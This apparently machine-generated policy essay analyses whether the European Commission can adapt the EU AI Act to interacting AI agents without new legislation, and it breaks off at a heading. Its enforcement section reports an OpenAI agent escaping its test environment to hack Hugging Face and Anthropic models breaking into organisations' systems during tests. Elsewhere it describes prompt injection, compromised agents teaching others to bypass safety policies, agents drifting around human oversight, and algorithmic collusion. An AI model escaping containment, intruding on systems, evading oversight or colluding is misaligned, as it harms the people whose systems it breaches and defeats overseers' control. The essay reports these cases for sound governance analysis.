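# How far the European Commission can extend the EU AI Act to ecosystems of AI agents without new legislation

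## AI agents, their interactions, and the tools the AI Act gives the Commission

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, requires some firms to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Nearly all of these duties concern one model or system at a time and fall on the firm responsible for it.

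AI agents fit that design awkwardly. An agent is software that can, for example, restock a warehouse by looking up prices, comparing suppliers and placing orders without a person approving each step. When many agents from different firms deal with one another or read the same data, they can cause harm that no single agent would cause alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can adapt parts of the Act on its own authority and publish its interpretation of the rest. Whether that is enough to address harms that arise between agents, without a new law passed by the European Parliament and the Council (where national governments sit), depends on a few definitions and on the legal force of five instruments.

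### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for example by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment interface. The European Commission's official Q&A page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, confirms that the Act does not define the term.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents more fully, using five traits. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and decides their order. It calls outside tools, which the paper treats as the critical difference from a standalone language model. It carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. It changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email, moving money or overwriting a file, and it adjusts its plan based on the results. One of the paper's examples is an accounting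 agent that extracts figures from PDF invoices, checks them against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers the payment through the bank's interface.

An agent ecosystem is a large number of AI agents, usually with several makers and users, that interact with each other or depend on the same models, tools or data.

### What changes when many agents interact

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the standard overview of the risks from interacting AI agents. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. The report criticizes developers for testing AI systems in isolation, because these systems will soon interact, and a system that works as intended on its own can still contribute to serious harm across the network.

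The researchers sort the failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from the agents. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. In a small experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American custom of pulling right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian custom of pulling left. Although each copy followed its own convention correctly, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

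Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome among agents with different goals that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. They illustrate this with a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the fifteen models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Collusion is the reverse problem, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

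Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, mechanisms that can produce such failures regardless of the agents' goals. They add that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have knowledge that others lack | A trading agent with profit as its only training goal learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
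| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections can alter the behaviour of the whole group | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly; by the eighth rewrite, correct answers to factual questions about them had fallen from about 96% to under 60% |
| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of developers and users, can favour harmful behaviour | Over successive generations of a cooperation game, GPT-4 agents started near 70% cooperation and declined, while Claude agents stayed around 80–90% |
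| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops | The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Without believable promises agents lose the gains from cooperation, but the same ability makes threats believable | Ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the data after payment |
| Emergent agency | A group can have abilities or goals that no member has | A capable, well-guarded model and a weaker, unguarded one produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts together, and in under 3% alone |
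| Multi-agent security | Links between agents open new routes for attack | A single doctored image could spread hostile instructions through a network of up to one million agents |

Most of the experiments used models that developers replaced long ago, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanisms matter more here, and three of them recur in the debate about the Act.

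A cascade is a failure that spreads because each agent reacts to what the others have just done. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes while high-frequency trading programs bought and sold at almost eight times the previous day's volume. Hammond and colleagues report that later research concluded the programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. No one lost money, but the case shows that two programs are enough to create such a loop, even when no one intends harm.

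Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 9% across all markets with more than one station, and by 28% where two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues think the figures strongly suggest that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. Such collusion is difficult to regulate because higher margins are only indirect evidence and there is no message or agreement for an investigator to find. An algorithm may learn that undercutting its rival is unprofitable, even if its developer never intended this, and existing law may not treat the result as unlawful.

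Agents can fail simultaneously without interacting. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so many agents from apparently unrelated firms run on the same few models and share their blind spots. If an update left one model unable to tell a decimal comma from a thousands separator, every accounting agent on that model would misread the same kinds of invoices at the same time. A shared data feed has the same effect, because agents with similar strategies will respond to the same signal together. The evidence for this kind of failure is thinner than for the other two. None of the thirteen case studies in the report isolates it among language-model agents, so the argument rests on how concentrated the industry is.

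### The purchasing agents: an invented case

In a hypothetical case, 3,000 firms run 20,000 purchasing agents between them. Eight system providers built the agents on four general-purpose models from three model providers. Two of the models took less computing power to train than the Act's threshold for extra duties. All the agents read prices from the same feed. One morning, a false entry in the feed lists a component far below its real price, and thousands of agents buy it at once.

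No single agent breaks a rule. Each was instructed to buy when the price fell below a certain level, read a price below that level, and bought within its firm's budget. The average firm runs six or seven agents and sees one sensible order from each. The average system provider has 2,500 agents in the field and, if it monitors them at all, may notice more activity than usual that morning. Nobody involved sees all the orders or has a duty to compile them.

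In the terms of Hammond and colleagues, the case begins as a simultaneous failure. It can turn into a cascade if the rush of orders moves the real price and other agents respond. It involves no collusion, since the agents do not work together. The Hammond report describes a similar case in a footnote on the flash crash, where agents with similar strategies all buy or sell at the same moment in response to a common signal. According to the footnote, the problem could grow much larger if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of agents that only look diverse.

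### The Act's terms, applied to the case

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system may or may not adapt after release. Each purchasing agent meets this definition.

A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The eight companies that built the agents and the three that built the models are therefore all providers, and the 3,000 firms are deployers. A household's shopping agent would have a provider but no deployer, because the use is personal. Nannini and colleagues stress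 that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulatory objects, the model and the system, whose providers may be different companies with different obligations.

The company that runs the price feed falls outside this scheme, even though the false entry was its mistake. Article 3 lists six kinds of "operator": providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A business that sells data but no AI does not fit any of these categories.

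A provider's duties depend largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. A system is high-risk under Chapter III of the Act either because of the product it belongs to (Annex I covers machinery and medical devices, for instance) or because its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists specific use cases under eight broad headings. Chapter III requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things, but these duties apply only from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

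Annex III covers agents that judge people's creditworthiness, but not agents that process invoices or buy components. The 20,000 agents are therefore ordinary AI systems with few duties attached. Their number makes no difference, because each system is classified separately according to its purpose.

One definition in Article 3 does mention interaction between AI systems. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". The provider of a high-risk system must therefore consider how interaction with other AI systems could lead to misuse of its own. This definition does not cover the purchasing agents either, because their providers intended them to buy when the price looks low.

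A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. All four models in the case qualify, so their providers have a set of basic duties under Chapter V of the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. A model is presumed to have systemic risk based on its training compute, or the Commission can designate it individually.

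The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from finance, where the term means that trouble at one institution can bring down others through their connections. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which is the chain of businesses from the model's developer to the final user.

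The last condition seems to describe a cascade, but the first is harder for a cascade to meet because it ties the risk to what a leading model can do. In the purchasing case, the harm came from a wrong number and from many buyers trusting it. A twenty-line script reading the same feed would have placed the same orders, so the harm is hard to call specific to high-impact capabilities, even for the two models above the compute threshold. A defect inside one of those models that spread to thousands of agents would fit the definition better. The Act's wording therefore distinguishes between two accidents that would look identical to the firms that had to pay for them.

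### Who applies the Act

The AI Office supervises GPAI models and some AI systems, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. Under Article 3, the Office is a function of the Commission rather than an independent agency, and references to the Office count as references to the Commission. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes it as the body with powers to monitor and enforce the GPAI rules.

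Under Article 65 of the EU AI Act, the AI Board has one representative from each member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes part as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board advises the Commission and national governments on applying the Act consistently. The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, who support enforcement and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks under Article 90. A separate advisory forum represents companies, civil society and academia.

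In the purchasing case, the AI Office would examine the three model providers, while authorities in perhaps a dozen countries would examine the system providers and deployers.

### The tools, ranked by legal force

| Tool | Who adopts it and whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Amending regulation | Parliament and the Council adopt it on a proposal from the Commission, and it binds everyone within the Act's scope |
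| Delegated act | The Commission adopts it, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council, and it binds everyone whom the changed or supplemented provision covers |
| Implementing act | The Commission adopts it under the control of a committee of member-state representatives, and it binds those who must apply or follow the provision in question |
| Guidelines | The Commission publishes them, and they bind neither firms nor courts |
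| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it with providers and others under the AI Office's guidance, and it binds nobody, though a provider can sign it to show that it meets its duties |

Parliament and the Council can rewrite any part of the Act, including its definitions, through an amending regulation. The Commission cannot adopt such a regulation alone, and its own tools do not allow changes that extensive. The first substantive example is the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act's application. On 16 June 2026, Parliament approved the text it had agreed with the Council (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final act is dated 8 July (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and entered into force on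 27 July, three days after publication (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The process took a little over eight months, so new legislation need not be slow when both institutions want it.

A delegated act is the strongest tool the Commission itself holds. It can amend or supplement only non-essential parts of the law, and only where the Act grants the power. Such powers can loosen duties as well as add them. For example, the recently added Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit certain duties for high-risk products where other EU product laws already give equal or better protection (consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The overall level of protection must not fall. This power would not help with the purchasing agents, which are not high-risk products.

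An implementing act is also binding, but it sets out how to apply a provision without changing it. For example, Article 68 instructs the Commission to set up the scientific panel by an implementing act. The Commission could not use an implementing act to add "group of agents" to the list of things the Act regulates.

The Commission can act faster through guidelines. Its guidelines on the definition of an AI system break the definition into seven elements, including autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that these guidelines are not legally binding and will be updated when necessary. A firm that disagrees with the Commission's interpretation can argue for a different one in court, where judges interpret the Act for themselves.

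A code of practice gives more practical detail than the Commission's other tools, down to which tests a company should run, but it also depends most on companies agreeing to sign it. In the purchasing case, the three model providers could sign the existing code for GPAI models. The firm that runs the price feed has no duties under the Act, so it has no compliance to demonstrate by signing.

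## The view that the Act already covers agents and can be adapted by interpretation

The European Commission's starting position is that AI agents do not need their own legal category. It concludes in its Q&A page on agents that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a GPAI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". On this view, guidelines, technical standards and enforcement can settle whatever the Act leaves unclear, without new legislation from Parliament and the Council.

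### The Commission's reading

On this view, an agent typically contains at least one GPAI model and usually has some kind of interface, which a recital of the Act treats as one of the components that turn a model into a system. The model and interface together are therefore an AI system, so the rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission admits that it cannot be more precise than "typically", because people use the word "agent" for quite different products.

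In November 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, gave the Commission's initial views on agents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, then asked for clarification and warned that the definition of an AI system might not cover the actions agents take by themselves, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). Article 3 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and a bank transfer is none of these. The objection still looks weak, because the list is open-ended and an agent has to decide on a transfer before making it.

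By April 2026 Virkkunen was more specific. She said that agents fall under the Act as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, and that the transparency rules for generative AI also apply to them, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*. A general-purpose AI system is built on a GPAI model and can serve many purposes. This classification affects who supervises an agent more than what its provider has to do.

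The provider's obligations depend on the agent's function, but two of the Act's prohibitions apply to every agent. An agent may not manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Commission notes that providers may need to build safeguards into their agents to comply. These bans protect people, so a purchasing agent that tricked another firm's agent into overpaying would probably not break them unless it also deceived a person.

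Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, a telephone hotline run by AI must announce this at the start of the call, but an assistant that only trained employees use is exempt. If one of the purchasing agents phones a person at a supplier, it has to identify itself as AI, but it doesn't have to when it places the order with the supplier's own agent, because no person is involved in that exchange.

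An agent that judges creditworthiness will also be subject to the high-risk requirements once those apply. The Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates an agent's underlying model as one with systemic risk. Providers of such models must then account for agentic use when they manage risks.

The Act can cover an agent without imposing any duties. The European Commission explains in its general Q&A that firms can sell AI systems in the EU without meeting any requirements if the systems fall outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories. When the Act was first proposed, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would fall outside these categories. Most of the 20,000 purchasing agents belong in this group.

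The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and says that the AI Office is monitoring developments and will consider strategies for the risks "if need be". An earlier version of the page, from before the Digital Omnibus, contains the same argument and caveat. The Commission has since updated only the application dates and the status of a code of practice.

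The Commission has taken one practical step. The AI Office's call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety includes a separate contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The Office will need this expertise to challenge a provider's own account of how safe its agents are, although the contract puts no duty on any provider. It is unclear whether the work will cover groups of agents. On the Q&A page, the Commission mentions such groups only to note that some people call them "agentic AI", and it does not discuss failures that arise between agents from different firms.

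### The case for a law that does not name agents

The Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof", and there is a reasonable argument for this. Legislators wrote the text before highly capable agents existed, but they defined AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy", so nobody had to amend the definition when software began to place orders without asking for approval.

A law that named agents would have to define what counts as one. The Commission calls the border between agents and other AI blurry and still evolving. Wherever Parliament drew the line, some firms would redesign or relabel their products to fall on the side that suits them, and the definition might be out of date before the first court case. A broad definition avoids both problems, but someone has to work out what general duties mean for each new kind of product, and until then providers have to guess.

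The Commission can also change some parts of the Act, such as the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which it must review every year, and the threshold above which the Act presumes that a GPAI model has systemic risk. It regularly assesses whether the Act needs other changes, but those normally go through the full legislative procedure. Supporters of this view therefore see the annual review as a chance to add a dangerous new use of agents to Annex III without new legislation.

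Supporters of this view can also point to other legislation. *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes agents as already subject to extensive regulation, including data protection and cybersecurity law. Nannini and colleagues add the Digital Services Act, the Data Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, among others. An agent that leaks customer records can put its operator in breach of data protection law even if the agent is not classed as high-risk under the AI Act. These laws give good reason to doubt that agents are unregulated, but less reason to think that the AI Act is adequate, since the Commission cannot use its powers under the Act to fill gaps in the other laws.

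### Who would have to do what

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published a detailed version of this reading in June 2025 as *Ahead of the Curve*. Staes-Polet (2025) had presented the analysis that April in a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. He defines an agent technically as a GPAI model with "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, and operationally by its autonomy and its ability to interact with the world.

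Under this definition, Chapter V applies to the model and Chapter III can apply to the agent built on it. The Future Society matched a set of governance measures to individual articles and divided the responsibility among the firms along the value chain:

- The model provider documents the model and, if the model has systemic risk, assesses and reduces that risk.
- The system provider turns the model into an agent for a particular purpose and must meet the Chapter III requirements if that purpose is high-risk.
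- The deployer of a high-risk agent must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight.

Staes-Polet places particular responsibility on model providers, but a company cannot meet its own duties just by buying a compliant model. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* illustrates this with an agent that reads a customer's request and issues a refund within seconds. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. No single firm is likely to have all the answers, because the company knows its refund policy, the firm that built the agent knows where a person could have intervened, and the model provider knows most about how the model responds to a misleading request.

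The Future Society called on the EU to clarify how the Act applies to agents, as Werner reported in *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents* (2025). Two Future Society researchers, Gardhouse and Oueslati, were more critical in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), writing that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice.

Several of their examples concern the high-risk requirements. The Act's accuracy requirement assumes that someone can tell a right output from a wrong one, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, equity and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct allocation. The Act also requires a way to stop the system, but stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed, and there may be no safe state to return to. System providers must guard against attacks that include data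 poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. The Act does not name prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to read. Attackers have already used prompt injection to steal a user's login credentials.

Despite the title of their article, Gardhouse and Oueslati do not call for a new law in it. They want the harmonised technical standards for high-risk systems, which are running late, to address agents explicitly, and they want the AI Office to issue guidance for providers of models with systemic risk. Both remedies fit the view that the Act can be adapted by interpretation, provided that the standards and guidance are actually produced.

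### From the model provider to the agents

Because most agents are not high-risk systems, the claim that the Act already reaches their risks depends largely on Chapter V. The argument goes like this:

1. Agents run on general-purpose models.
2. Providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. In doing so, they must consider how other firms use their models, including in agents.
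4. The AI Office can therefore reach the risks of agents through the model providers.

The argument has practical appeal. In the purchasing case, the Office would deal with the three companies that provide the four models instead of the 3,000 firms that use the agents, and a safeguard built into a model would apply to every agent that runs on it. The argument also suits certain failures. If an update made one of the models misread decimal commas, its provider would be the right firm to contact, since no one else could find the fault or repair it for everyone.

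The claim that agents run on general-purpose models is roughly true. Whether the heavier duties apply to the riskiest models depends on which models the Commission classes as risky. Two of the four models in the purchasing case fall below the compute threshold, so only the basic duties apply to them unless the Commission designates them as risky.

When a failure involves several providers, however, the argument depends mainly on how far a model provider must examine other firms' use of its model. A provider can test whether its own model obeys a hostile instruction or misuses a payment tool. Its duties are much less clear when another company builds agents on the model, and those agents compete with agents on a rival's model and read a price that a fourth company got wrong.

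Suppose the 20,000 agents are split evenly among the four models. Two of the three model providers have one model each and could see at most 5,000 sensible purchases of a cheap component. The third has two models and could see 10,000, so no provider would see all 20,000. A provider that noticed the surge would still have to guess whether the price was a mistake or a bargain, and blocking the orders might deprive thousands of customers of a genuine discount.

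Gardhouse and Oueslati identify the same gap. They ask the AI Office how providers should address risks that emerge only from interactions between agents, where no single output is harmful. They note that the code of practice for GPAI models acknowledges such risks without explaining what mitigation requires, or "whether model providers bear any responsibility for it at all". Because they want to work within the Act, their doubt counts for more than it would from someone who wants to replace it.

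The difficulty is smaller when one company controls all the agents. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, distinguishes between products in which one provider coordinates several agents and interactions between agents from different companies. A single provider can test all the agents together before release and change any of them. When the agents come from different companies, the relevant design choices are spread across the value chain, and no company can test the combination its customers will end up using.

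Divided supervision makes this harder. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees an AI system if the same company or group built both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities oversee the rest. The European Parliament says the Omnibus strengthens the Office's role over general-purpose AI systems, but this does not help with the purchasing agents, because different companies built the agents and the models.

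### The first enforcement cases

The Commission began to apply this reasoning in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. At the end of July, a Commission official told reporters that the incidents highlighted the importance of monitoring by developers, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of AI acting outside human control.

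The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Virkkunen said the requests, which asked about safety, went to about ten firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, along with guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, 2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said they also dealt with "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Commission is therefore already asking model providers what happens after release, which is the point that matters most for agents.

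The EU's legal position is less secure than its public statements suggest. The EU insists that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and mitigate risks under threat of huge fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing out of its reach. Both incidents happened during tests. They are also the simplest kind of case for the Commission, since in each one the same company built the model and ran the test. A win for the AI Office would confirm that it can hold a developer responsible for its own agents, but would not settle who is responsible for a failure among agents from several companies.

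In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). If those reports are right, they weaken the argument that model providers' duties cover the risks from agents, even where a single company is involved, because a provider can hardly manage uses it cannot observe.

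In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations urged EU leaders that month to use the existing powers in full, including fines and removal from the market. They also asked for more capacity to check providers' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. At the Advisory Forum's meeting on 16 November, members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for future advice.

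## The view that interactions among agents need new legislation

Scholars who doubt the Act's adequacy often agree with the Commission about its scope. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) accepts that the Act applies to agents but argues that its rules fit them badly. In the paper's account, the Act assumes that a risk comes from one product, that a company can assess it at a fixed moment, and that a known set of companies can be held responsible for it. All three assumptions fail when agents from different firms interact. If the critics are right, guidelines cannot solve the problem, because it lies in what the Act regulates.

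The argument for a new law goes further than its main sources. Gardhouse and colleagues end by calling for regulators to have more expertise and capacity, and Nannini and colleagues wrote their paper to help providers comply with existing law. Both papers contain findings that support new legislation and some of the best arguments against it.

### Nobody answers for the interaction

The Act attaches its duties to models and systems. Gardhouse and colleagues call this "artifact-centric" regulation and argue that it misses much of what makes an agent risky, namely the tools it can use, the permissions it has and the environment it works in. They also describe a "many-hands problem", in which several companies each control part of a process and none of them sees the whole risk or has full responsibility for it.

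Companies that supply tools to agents are the clearest example, since they are usually neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies mainly on contracts between these suppliers and the providers of high-risk systems, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for them. The purchasing agents are not high-risk, so the Act does not even require a contract with the company that runs the price feed.

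Some threats arise only when agents interact. Nannini and colleagues describe hostile instructions that break one agent's safeguards and then spread to others, secret messages hidden in harmless-looking exchanges between agents, and attacks divided into steps that each seem innocent. They also cite a study in which researchers attacked working agents to find weaknesses, and one compromised agent used ordinary messages to teach others to bypass safety policies. They argue that better protection for each agent does not remove these threats, because someone has to enforce rules on the channel between the agents, a job the Act gives to nobody.

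Defenders of the Act can answer that if each agent has good safeguards, nobody needs to supervise the agents as a group. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this may oblige providers to prepare for failures that involve several agents. If every purchasing agent had been required to check an implausible price against a second source, the false entry would have done little damage, and nobody would have needed to monitor all 20,000 agents.

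This works for faults that an agent can detect. It works less well for tacit collusion, where each pricing program works as its owner intends but customers are harmed. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 9 limits risk management for those systems to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider could make its own agents check a second source, but it could not stop the other seven providers from choosing the same source.

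### Purposes fixed in advance, steps chosen later

The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, which the provider sets before release. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it runs. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and offered to deliver products in person. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The machine's purpose was the same throughout, so a classification based on purpose would not have changed either.

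An agent could also move into a high-risk use through its own steps. For example, a purchasing agent deciding whether to pay small suppliers in advance might start to score sole traders on how likely they are to go bankrupt. This resembles the creditworthiness checks in Annex III, although the provider never intended this use. Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, but in this example no company made the change.

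The provider still controls what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues point out that an instruction like "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. They want the limit built into the software interface, so that an agent that summarises emails can read messages but cannot send or delete them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes further checks while the agent is running, which can catch hostile inputs that nobody could have anticipated at the design stage. Neither measure requires a change to the Act.

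But the firm that uses the agent (the deployer) often sets its permissions, and the Act requires less of the deployer than of the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the provider of a high-risk system must design and explain oversight measures, but that the Act does not clearly require the deployer to put them in place.

"Intended purpose" is also open to interpretation. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission proposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. But Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that a general purpose is not enough to make a system high-risk, because Article 25 already covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk through later use. Final guidelines can clarify the Commission's position,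 and a court can settle the dispute, without an amendment. For a single agent, this ambiguity is therefore a weak argument for new legislation.

The argument for new legislation is stronger when permitted actions combine to cause harm. According to a survey that Nannini and colleagues cite, current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold. Each purchasing agent, for example, only made purchases, which it had permission to do.

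### Checks before sale and drift afterwards

The Act takes its method from EU product-safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

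This approach suits software that changes through separate updates. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, sets out three conditions for treating a software change as substantial:

- The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased.
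- Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

An agent can change without an update by carrying memories from one session to the next, finding new ways to combine its tools or taking on tasks outside its documented use. Nobody releases a new version, so there is no obvious date for a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues call this problem "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

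Only some changes in behaviour create this problem. If an agent chooses tools from a documented list and the provider has already tested that behaviour, there is no substantial modification. If the agent keeps training on its users' data, that may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered the learning. The hardest case is unplanned behavioural drift, such as an agent gradually developing ways around human oversight.

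Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if its provider cannot trace such drift. The provider then cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment, so the agent fails the Act's requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale. They published this conclusion in April 2026 as a statement of current law. The Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk requirements, so providers do not yet have to prove that their agents meet them. The conclusion also does not cover agents that are not high-risk or agents whose drift the provider can trace.

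Defenders of the Act can use the same finding to argue that the law is already strict, because it keeps off the market any agent whose drift cannot be traced, and that providers can comply by making drift traceable. According to Nannini and colleagues, a provider can do this by saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing the agent when the difference passes a defined limit. The main obstacle is technical, so new legislation would not remove it. Nannini and colleagues report that no published tools yet exist for evaluating drift among several agents.

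The argument from drift is stronger for groups, because Article 3(23) concerns changes to an individual AI system. Suppose 200 purchasing agents read the price feed in January and 20,000 read it in December. A false price could then trigger a hundred times as many orders, even if every saved version of every agent were identical. The providers would have nothing to reassess, and nobody has a duty to count the agents on the feed.

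### No authority sees the links

The authorities already receive a lot of information. A model provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. If it follows the code of practice, it also submits its safety framework and a report on each model. Providers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database. Both kinds of provider must report serious incidents. The authorities can also learn of problems from whistleblowers, public complaints and the scientific panel.

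These channels mostly concern one model or one system at a time. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing interactions between agents requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no single company can obtain. Incident reports are a poor substitute because the duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the harm. When thousands of agents buy the same component, it is hard to say that any one of them caused the surge. The think tank interface also points out in a policy brief that some harms are observable only over time or at scale.

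Public information does not fill the gap. Nannini and colleagues cite an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. In the Notre Dame Law Review, Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make agents more visible.

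However, authorities can demand information they do not receive automatically. National market surveillance authorities can require documents and datasets, inspect premises without warning and, under certain conditions, examine source code. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information that the Act already requires.

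These powers are more useful for investigating an accident than for preventing one. An authority could trace some of the orders after the purchasing rush, but it would have had little reason beforehand to ask eight system providers and 3,000 firms which price feed their agents used. Pooling existing records would not have revealed the problem either, because the agents are not high-risk and their providers would not have had to document these links.

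### Duties for whoever coordinates the agents

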